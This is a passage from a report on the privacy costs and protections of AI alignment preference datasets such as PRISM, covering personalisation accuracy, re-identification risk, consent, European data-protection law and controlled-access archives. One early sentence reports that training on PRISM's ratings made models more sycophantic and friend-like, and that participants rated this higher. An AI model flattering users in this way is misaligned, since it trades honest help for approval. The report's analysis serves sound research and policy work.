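The 1.5-point figure is probably an underestimate. Adjusting for length shrank the pooled model's lead more than the individual model's, so more of the pooled model's appeal came from longer responses. *Drift* (2025) points out that PRISM has at most 50 usable examples per participant, too few to build a reliable reward model of one person. The responses were also too similar to reveal some differences in values. Individual training might gain considerably more from Community Alignment's longer records and more varied responses.

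However, some of the measured benefit may not be worth keeping. Training on PRISM's ratings made the models more sycophantic and more likely to act like a friend, and participants gave higher ratings for both. A privacy measure that lowered average ratings by a point could be removing flattery as well as useful adaptation.

*PRISM-X* also tested how well a detailed profile predicts a person's preferences without any rating history. GPT-4o received each participant's demographics and self-written statements, read their four conversations, and tried to pick the one they had ranked first. It succeeded 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Participants' own ratings agreed with their first choice only 69 per cent of the time, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100 per cent.

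The experiment also shows how the code increases privacy risk. About 16 new conversations per person are linked to the original PRISM profiles, so a returning participant who had six conversations under one code now has around 22. Participants' preferences also seem stable, as 92 per cent agreed that the instructions they had written for an AI in 2023 still reflected what they wanted. Stable preferences keep old data useful for personalisation, but they also help an attacker who compares records made years apart.

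### Where coarse profiles do cost something

New users have no history for a model to learn from. The individually trained model in *PRISM-X* gives them a generic set of numbers learned from all users, so they get roughly what pooled training provides. *PRIME* describes personalisation with five or fewer past interactions as still difficult. Demographics did not help with new people in Orlikowski and colleagues' experiments. They are most likely to help on political questions, where a single answer about political orientation may help more than age, gender and education together. Asking new users to rate a few carefully chosen responses would probably work better than asking about their demographics or political orientation.

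Fairness studies need demographic fields even if those fields predict nothing about individuals. When Occhipinti and colleagues gave their 23 models no demographic profile, the models matched white participants' ratings better than Black participants'. In models without instruction training, the gap was equivalent to moving more than a third of the ratings by one step on a five-point scale. Finding this gap required demographic data, because codes alone do not show which group a participant belongs to.

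Small groups that combine several attributes are even harder to study. Occhipinti and colleagues combined at most two attributes at a time because narrower profiles included too few people to estimate a group's ratings. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of an average is about 9 points for PRISM's eight Indigenous participants and about 14 for its three Sikh participants. Errors of this size could hide even large differences. Removing these labels from PRISM therefore loses less statistical evidence than one might expect. The loss is greater if researchers hope to combine small groups from several datasets, since eight people in each of ten studies would make a usable sample.

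Group studies also need some kind of code. Kirk and colleagues allowed for the fact that several conversations came from the same person, which they could not have done with shuffled rows. Suppose each participant contributes m conversations, and any two by the same person have a correlation of ρ. Treating them as independent understates the standard error of an average by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

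With six conversations and a correlation of 0.3, the true error is about 1.6 times the error a researcher would calculate. Chance differences between groups would then look significant far too often.

### Publishing ratings and profiles separately

Publishing two files could serve both kinds of research. The personalisation file would keep codes and ratings but leave out demographics, and the group-comparison file would keep coarse demographics under different codes. This fails if both files contain the same conversations, because anyone could match them and rebuild the full record. Removing the texts may not be enough, since a long sequence of slider scores is nearly as distinctive.

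A team could avoid this by putting each participant in only one of the files. That halves both samples, and might leave only four of PRISM's eight Indigenous participants in each. It also prevents researchers from using the files to check whether personalisation works equally well for everyone. For example, comparing how much individual training helps older and younger participants requires the ratings, code and age of the same person. The team could run such checks itself and publish the results, but outsiders would have to trust them.

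Another option is to replace the code with a label for a group of people who rate alike. Sorensen and colleagues grouped participants by value profile and gave everyone in a group the same description. Two groups kept 60 per cent of the useful information in DICES and 51 per cent in the political survey, and eight groups did about as well in both as a separate profile for each person. In the other two large datasets, the groups kept much less, though at least 20 per cent. In the political survey and a dataset about hate speech, four groups also predicted ratings better than the most informative single demographic attribute.

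With eight equal groups, about 190 PRISM participants would share each label, but the label would still reveal something about each person's values. In the political survey, one group consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives, although the sorting method did not use respondents' self-described politics. A friend who correctly guessed a participant's group could learn an attribute that the publisher had left out. The team would also have to choose the groups before release, so outside researchers could not test a different way of dividing people.

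### What happens when a person's style is removed

Few experiments apply a privacy protection to personal text and then measure how much personalisation survives. *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs* (Arefin and Hammad, 2026) did this with the tweets of 250 people. Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrased one tweet per person, using that person's other tweets as a guide to their style. Two other models then judged which seemed more personal to that user, and chose the paraphrase over the real tweet 49.7 per cent of the time, so the paraphrases seemed about as personal as the originals.

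Next, Claude rewrote each person's tweets in formal prose without slang, cultural references, personal details or specialist terms. A second model checked the result and sent back any text that still seemed identifying. On average, 94.8 per cent of the rewritten histories were judged to have kept their meaning. But when Claude used these histories as its guide, the judges preferred its paraphrase only 13.0 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the paraphrase in 22.4 per cent of cases and GPT-4.1 in 3.6 per cent. A smaller test with human judges showed the same pattern.

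The drop is large, but it was measured on a task that is entirely about style. Personalised alignment more often tries to predict which response someone will prefer, and rewriting their text in formal prose may preserve their opinion of a blunt answer even if it removes their slang. The rewriting also removed style and facts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the drop.

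The privacy gain is less certain than the loss, because Arefin and Hammad counted how many histories still contained each kind of revealing material but did not try to re-identify anyone. The share of histories containing slang fell from 98.8 per cent to zero. The share containing details of personal life fell only from 81.6 to 48.4 per cent, and those details would be more useful than slang to an attacker who searches the web. A more relevant experiment would rewrite PRISM participants' prompts and comments, retrain a personalised model, and measure both the model's accuracy and the success of a real attack on the rewritten texts.

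### Costs field by field

The table assumes an attacker who knows that the target took part. "No known measurement" means that the loss could be large or small.

| Field | Main use | Identifying power | Cheapest protection | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age band, gender, education, work and marital status | Comparing groups | Weak alone, strong in combination | Broader categories | Almost none for predicting known individuals if a code remains, according to Orlikowski and colleagues, who tested age, gender, race and education. For group comparisons in alignment data, no known measurement |
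| Countries of birth and residence | Comparing regions | Strong where a country has few participants | World regions | No known measurement |
| Religion and ethnicity, in categories | Checking whether minorities are worse off | Strong for small categories | Merging small categories | The smallest groups disappear. Effect on models: no known measurement |
| Religion and ethnicity, in participants' own words | Creating new categories later | Very strong if the wording is unusual | Leaving them out | No known measurement |
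| Political orientation | Predicting political opinions | Moderate | A few broad positions | No known measurement |
| Participant code | Fitting a model to one person; estimating errors correctly | None alone, but it joins all the other fields | A label shared by people who rate alike | About 1.5 points out of 100 in *PRISM-X* with no code at all. Two shared labels kept 51–60% of the useful information in two of Sorensen and colleagues' datasets |
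| Ratings and choices | Training reward models | Weak unless the attacker has similar ratings to compare | Randomly reversing some choices | About one percentage point of accuracy for a shared model at ε = 1 per choice. For individual models, no known measurement |
| Conversations | Showing what each rating was about | Strong | Rewriting, or ready-made prompts | About a quarter of the research content in the most heavily protected interviews. For personalisation, no known measurement |
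| Self-descriptions and written reasons | Inferring a person's values | Strong for anyone who knows the writer | A short summary of values | No known measurement |
| Finishing times | Checking data quality | Nearly unique to anyone with a matching log | Rounding to the month | No known measurement, but probably very small |

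## Consent, data protection law and controlled access

The protections compared so far alter either the data or what a model can learn from them. A research team can also leave the records unchanged and either ask participants to accept the risk of publishing them or limit who sees the files. How well this works depends on what participants understood when they agreed and on whether the files legally count as information about identifiable people.

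### What PRISM's participants agreed to

Kirk and colleagues showed every participant a consent form before the survey, explaining that they would release the data publicly for future research, with codes instead of names. They promised to remove identifying information before sharing the data and not to disclose anyone's identity in any release or publication.

The form listed demographic information, such as age, nationality and religion, and the short written survey answers as details that could identify a participant. The public files contain both. A participant who read this list and the promise to remove identifying information could reasonably have expected the team to remove those details. The team probably meant that it would remove direct identifiers, which its automatic scan looked for. The list also left out the conversations, in which participants discussed their families, work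 and beliefs.

The consent form did not explain that a colleague or a stranger might combine these details to find someone's record. Its only comment on the level of risk followed a warning that models might produce harmful text, and compared the risks to those of using a service like ChatGPT. The comparison is fair for harmful text, but ChatGPT users' conversations are not normally published next to their religion and country of birth. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge the risk of re-identification in their paper, which appeared after the participants had agreed. However, an Oxford ethics committee had approved the study, and the attacks on Anthropic's interviews were still two years away.

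### Withdrawing after publication

Participants could withdraw their data within 14 days of submitting them. Data collection ended on 22 December 2023, so the last withdrawal deadline passed in early January. The dataset came out in April 2024, so participants had to decide whether to withdraw before they could see their published records.

The dataset's terms are more generous than the form. Anyone in the dataset can ask for removal, and Kirk and colleagues undertake to delete the entries within 30 days of verifying the person's identity. (The same terms rule out further updates, so deletions are presumably an exception.)

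Deleting a participant's data from the official files does not remove it from other people's copies. PRISM's licence lets anyone copy, adapt and redistribute the participants' writing if they give credit. One derived dataset on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, contains material from 6,187 of the 8,011 conversations, by 1,309 participants. It includes PRISM's participant codes, so a reader can still look up each person's survey answers in the original. Its description credits PRISM but does not repeat the ban on re-identification. If a participant asked the Oxford team for removal, their prompts would stay in this copy until its publisher also deleted them.

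Under European law, an organisation that must erase data it has published must also take reasonable steps to tell others who hold copies. But people can download PRISM without registering, so its team has no list of whom to tell. Even a complete list would not guarantee removal. If ten people held copies and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of honouring a request, the chance that all ten would delete the record would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

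### The dispute over Anthropic's interviews

On 5 December 2025, the day after Anthropic published the interviews, Li sent the company the method and results of the attack and a few examples to check. Li asked Anthropic to take the dataset down, or at least hide it temporarily, and to inform the participants and ask for their consent again.

Li argued that participants might have expected the release to be anonymous. In interviews with the general workforce, the AI interviewer told people that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Li also pointed out that Anthropic had not disclosed its full consent process, so outsiders could not check what else participants knew.

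Anthropic's research and privacy staff replied that participants had consented to the public release of their raw transcripts. They said Anthropic had advised participants not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic then changed the dataset's description to make clear that the consent covered raw transcripts. It had done nothing further by 8 January 2026, when Li's account ends. Researchers kept using the transcripts in 2026.

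If participants knew that their unedited interviews would be public, Anthropic's answer is strong because the redaction gave them more protection than they had agreed to. Li quotes an assurance from the general workforce interviews, but the transcripts Li matched came from scientists. A careful reader could also take the assurance as a promise only about Anthropic's own use of the answers.

The advice to leave out identifying details is a weaker defence. Li found that the interviewer's follow-up questions sometimes drew out details that together made a project easy to find. Few people can judge during an interview which individually harmless facts, when combined, will let someone find their name with a search engine. A participant could therefore agree to let strangers read the transcript without realising that those strangers may be able to identify them.

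Anthropic's wording also matters for later participants. Li notes that the company planned to recruit more interviewees through its chatbot, Claude, and told them it might publish "anonymized responses". A person who reads that phrase would expect strong protection against being identified.

### The European test of anonymity

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data, so calling a dataset anonymous amounts to claiming that the GDPR does not apply to it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explains the boundary between the two in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The board invited comments on the draft until 30 October 2026.

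Data are personal if they relate to someone whom a person with access could identify by means "reasonably likely to be used". Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on what other information an attacker could get, how much time and money the attack would need, and what technology is available. Data are anonymous if the risk of identification is insignificant in practice, even if it is not zero. Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others so that they can be treated differently, which an attacker can sometimes do without learning their name.

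The EDPB's list of possible attackers includes friends, colleagues and neighbours as well as journalists and criminals. The EDPB warns data holders not to assume that nobody would try, because motives change and people sometimes identify someone by accident. It also expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper and faster, and advises holders to reassess old data periodically. A file that was anonymous when published can therefore become personal data.

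Under the draft, data that meet all three of its criteria count as anonymous. No regulator has published an assessment of PRISM, but the criteria are easy to compare with its files.

| Criterion | What it requires | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | No combination of values belongs to only one person | Not met. Nearly every participant's set of slider answers is unique |
| No linkage | Nobody can match a record to information about the same person elsewhere | Probably not met. The profiles contain facts that also appear in other records |
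| No inference | Nobody can learn something about a particular person that depends on that person's own data | Not met if an attacker knows that the person took part and everyone who fits the profile gave the same answer |

The EDPB suggests opinion survey answers as an example of data likely to meet the linkage criterion, provided they come without demographic details that someone could trace to a person. PRISM and Community Alignment deliberately include such details.

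When a dataset fails a criterion, its holder must still assess whether the failure would help anyone identify a person. PRISM's unique slider answers, for instance, would not help someone who has never seen the participant's answers before. Its profiles pose a greater risk because the files are public, and a friend who knows that someone took part can search them. PRISM would be very hard to defend as anonymous under this test.

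Under the test, one identifiable person is also enough to make a whole dataset personal data if the holder cannot separate the identifiable records from the rest. But a match counts only if the attacker can tell that it is right. In one of the EDPB's examples, a method correctly infers one employee's salary but does not count as effective, because nobody can tell which employee it got right. In the attacks on transcripts, confidence ratings helped attackers separate right names from wrong ones, so such ratings also bear on whether the transcripts are legally personal data.

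The UK kept a very similar law when it left the EU. The EDPB's guidance is a good indication of how European regulators would treat a comparable release, though it does not bind the British regulator that oversees Oxford.

### Religion, ethnicity and the legal basis for research

The GDPR has stricter rules for "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religious beliefs, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. An organisation may not process such data unless an exemption applies, such as explicit consent or research with suitable safeguards. The EDPB points out that anonymising the data counts as processing, so it needs an exemption too.

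Deleting the religion and ethnicity columns from PRISM would not exempt it from these rules, because participants discuss their faith, health and politics in the conversations. The EDPB cites a ruling against Meta in which the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the stricter rules apply to a whole dataset if it mixes sensitive and ordinary data that the holder cannot process separately. Free text is a clear example of such a mix.

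Agreeing to join a study is also different from giving consent as the legal basis for data use. People can withdraw legal consent at any time, so a 14-day limit on withdrawal would be hard to defend if consent were the legal basis. Universities often rely on the public interest in research instead, which can limit a participant's right to have data erased. PRISM's form does not name a legal basis. The EDPB issued draft guidance on scientific research in April 2026, which Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* describes as an attempt to give researchers more clarity.

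### Contractual bans on re-identification

PRISM's terms forbid users from re-identifying anyone, including by combining the data with other sources. Such a ban probably deters universities and companies, which have reputations and ethics boards to consider. It has much less effect on a manager who searches the data for one of their employees and tells nobody.

The EDPB gives contractual bans on re-identification limited weight. It generally assumes that people obey the law, so a data holder can usually disregard a method of identification that the law forbids, unless there is evidence that people break that law. It does not assume the same of contracts, because the parties can change or ignore them. The holder should use a contract only to support technical measures, and should check that it can be verified and enforced.

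The UK has had a suitable prohibition since 2018, when it became a crime to re-identify de-identified personal data knowingly or recklessly without the data holder's permission. People who test the protection in the public interest and promptly report what they find have a defence. PRISM's terms contain no such exception. Read literally, they also forbid users to infer "sensitive information", which would cover a privacy test that guesses participants' religion from their conversations. A blanket ban can therefore discourage research that would measure the risk, while doing little to stop someone who works in secret.

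### EDPS v SRB

The leading ruling on coded data is the CJEU's *Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors affected by one of its decisions. According to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*, the SRB replaced their names with random codes that only it could reverse. It then passed comments to another organisation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told people about this recipient.

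Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) summarises what the court decided:

- A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it.
- Coded data are not always personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone from them.
- The duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, so it does not depend on what the recipient could do.

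Ratings and written reasons are participants' opinions, so a publisher could hardly argue that an alignment dataset is only about the models. The ruling could still help a team that shares coded files with a few outside researchers. If those researchers have no realistic way of identifying participants, the files may be anonymous for them while remaining personal data for the team. When collecting the data, the team would still have to tell participants who would receive it.

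A public release benefits much less, because its recipients include anyone who knows a participant. The EDPB argues that data also count as personal for an organisation that is reasonably likely to pass them to someone who could identify the people in them.

### Recent fines and the Digital Omnibus

Regulators have recently acted against a company that treated detailed records as anonymous. CNIL's *Health data* (2026) announces that the French regulator fined a subsidiary of IQVIA, a health data company, €5 million. The subsidiary ran two large databases, one with data from about 14,000 pharmacies. GRC Report's *France’s Privacy Regulator Calls IQVIA’s Bluff With €5 Million Health Data Fine* reports that IQVIA called the databases anonymous. The regulator disagreed because someone using reasonable means might still re-identify people, and it found that pharmacies had not told customers about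 the transfers. Hennis's *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (2026) reports that Italy separately fined IQVIA €7 million over supposedly anonymous data. These cases concern health data, and neither decides how regulators would treat chatbot ratings. But a research team that plans to call coded individual records anonymous should expect to be asked whether someone could re-identify the people in them.

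The definition of personal data may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. As White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, one amendment would have established that data are not necessarily personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change, warning about its effect on pseudonymised data.

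The member states dropped this amendment from their negotiating position, announced on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They would keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. Final negotiations could not start until the European Parliament had agreed its own position, which it had not done when White wrote on 22 October.

The member states' text would also let developers use sensitive data to train AI models, subject to safeguards. This provision could matter more for alignment datasets than the definition does. Privacy campaigners at noyb object in *AI* (2026) that it creates "massive loopholes for AI".

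### How US rules differ

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes the purpose of de-identification as legal rather than technical, since it determines which rules apply. HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, accepts data as de-identified if the holder removes 18 listed kinds of identifier and does not know of a way to identify anyone from the rest. The holder can instead have an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small. But HIPAA covers organisations such as hospitals and insurers, so it would not normally apply to what a research participant tells a chatbot about an illness.

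California's consumer privacy law, the CCPA, treats data as de-identified only if no one could reasonably link it to a particular person. The business must also commit publicly not to re-identify the data and bind recipients to the same duty by contract. Contractual bans are therefore part of the Californian definition, whereas European regulators treat them only as support for other measures. The CCPA applies to certain businesses, so it would not usually cover a university team.

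### How controlled access changes the risk

If a dataset is public, everyone who knows a participant can search it. Controlled access shortens the list of possible attackers without changing the records. Suppose a participant has 600 acquaintances. If a team gave access to 200 researchers picked at random from 260 million American adults, the expected number of those researchers who knew the participant would be

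200 × 600 / 260,000,000 ≈ 0.0005

or about one in 2,000. The real figure would be higher for a participant who works at a university, because researchers tend to know one another. Even so, this is a huge reduction in the most serious risk to PRISM's participants, which comes from people who already know that they took part.

The EDPB uses similar reasoning in its example of a medical research institute that keeps a table of diagnoses with each patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode, under strong security. A friend who knew that someone was in the table might work out that person's diagnosis. The institute considers the people who might realistically get access, including hackers and accidental recipients, and concludes that none of them would know who was in the table. The EDPB says that restrictions on access are not enough by themselves to make data anonymous, and that the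 holder must still examine what anyone who might gain access could do.

### A working example from social science

Social scientists have used controlled-access systems for years. *Understanding Society*, a survey that follows people in tens of thousands of British households, offers versions of its data with different levels of detail through the UK Data Service, a national archive.

Registered users can download the main version after accepting a licence that forbids attempts to identify anyone. A more detailed version adds the month of birth, finer codes for country and occupation, and uncapped incomes, but researchers must apply for it and justify the request. The most detailed version contains exact dates of birth and map references for people's postcodes, and researchers can use it only inside the archive's secure environment.

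To use that version, a researcher must complete training, pass a test and become accredited. The data owner must approve the project, and the researcher's institution must sign an agreement. The researcher then connects to the archive's server, normally from within the UK, and runs the analysis there. Researchers cannot download the records or copy text out, and staff check every table or chart before releasing it. If a researcher breaks the rules, the archive can suspend their access, and sometimes their institution's.

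Staff have to check results because tables can expose individuals, as the census showed. A common rule requires each figure to cover at least ten people. Under that rule, researchers could include PRISM's Sikh, Hindu and Indigenous participants in an analysis, but each group is too small for a separate average. Staff also have to compare new tables with earlier ones.

### Adapting it to alignment research

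Alignment researchers often want to export a trained model instead of a table, and archive staff cannot check a model for personal data by reading its parameters. The archive could require training under differential privacy, test the model with known privacy attacks, or keep it on the server and limit how researchers query it.

The secure environment would also need expensive processors, because researchers would have to run language models on the archive's own machines. They could not send transcripts to a commercial model over the internet, because the text would then leave the environment's control. The models that the archive could run itself are usually some months behind the best commercial ones.

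A future dataset like PRISM could combine open and restricted files:

| Access | Possible contents | Conditions | Research it would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | Survey answers in a few coarse columns, without codes or text; average scores for large groups | None beyond a licence | Describing the sample; comparing models across large groups |
| Registered download | Ratings of ready-made prompts and responses under random codes, without demographics | A verified name, accepted terms and a duty to delete records on request | Training reward models and fitting them to individuals |
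| Secure environment | Full profiles, conversations, self-descriptions and written reasons | An approved project, training and checked results | Studying small groups; testing whether personalisation works equally well for everyone |

Registration would give the team a list of people to contact when a participant withdraws. This would make deletion requests much more practical than they are with anonymous downloads, although it would not stop someone from making an unauthorised copy. The team would also need to keep the files from overlapping so that readers could not match them.

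Letting participants choose which files to appear in would respect their wishes better than a single yes or no. But people with unusual profiles have more reason to refuse open publication. If they refused, the open file would overrepresent the majority, and only researchers with restricted access could see how much it differed from the whole sample.

### The costs of controlled access

Open files let people use data in ways the original team did not plan. Other researchers have used PRISM to study whether prompts reveal demographics, compare ways of describing a person's values, and train personalised models. Many might still have done this work under controlled access, but applications, researcher training and output checks can take weeks or months. That delay matters more in a field where a model may be out of date within a few months.

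Controlled access also makes replication harder. A reviewer who doubts a result must apply for access, whereas with an open file they could download the data and repeat the analysis the same day. The archive must also have kept the same version of the records and software. If the team that collected the data decides who gets access, it could favour friendly applicants or turn down critics. An independent archive with published criteria would reduce this problem, but it would need funding for staff and computers for as long as it operates.

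Access rules are hardest to meet for researchers without a well-funded institution. An independent researcher may have nobody to sign the agreement, and a requirement to connect from the UK excludes most people elsewhere. PRISM recruited participants across the world partly because a few countries dominate alignment data. Strict access rules could prevent researchers in Kenya or Chile from studying answers from their own countries, while large laboratories with lawyers and data managers meet the conditions easily.

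Sending code to the data could lower this barrier. The archive would publish a test file of invented records with the same columns as the real one. A researcher anywhere could write a program on an ordinary computer and submit it to the archive, which would run it on the real records, check the results and send them back. The researcher would never see the records, so the archive could ask for fewer credentials, but staff would have to check that the output did not contain hidden personal details. This works well for planned comparisons, such as average scores by age group. It is much less suitable for reading conversations to find patterns that nobody had planned to measure.
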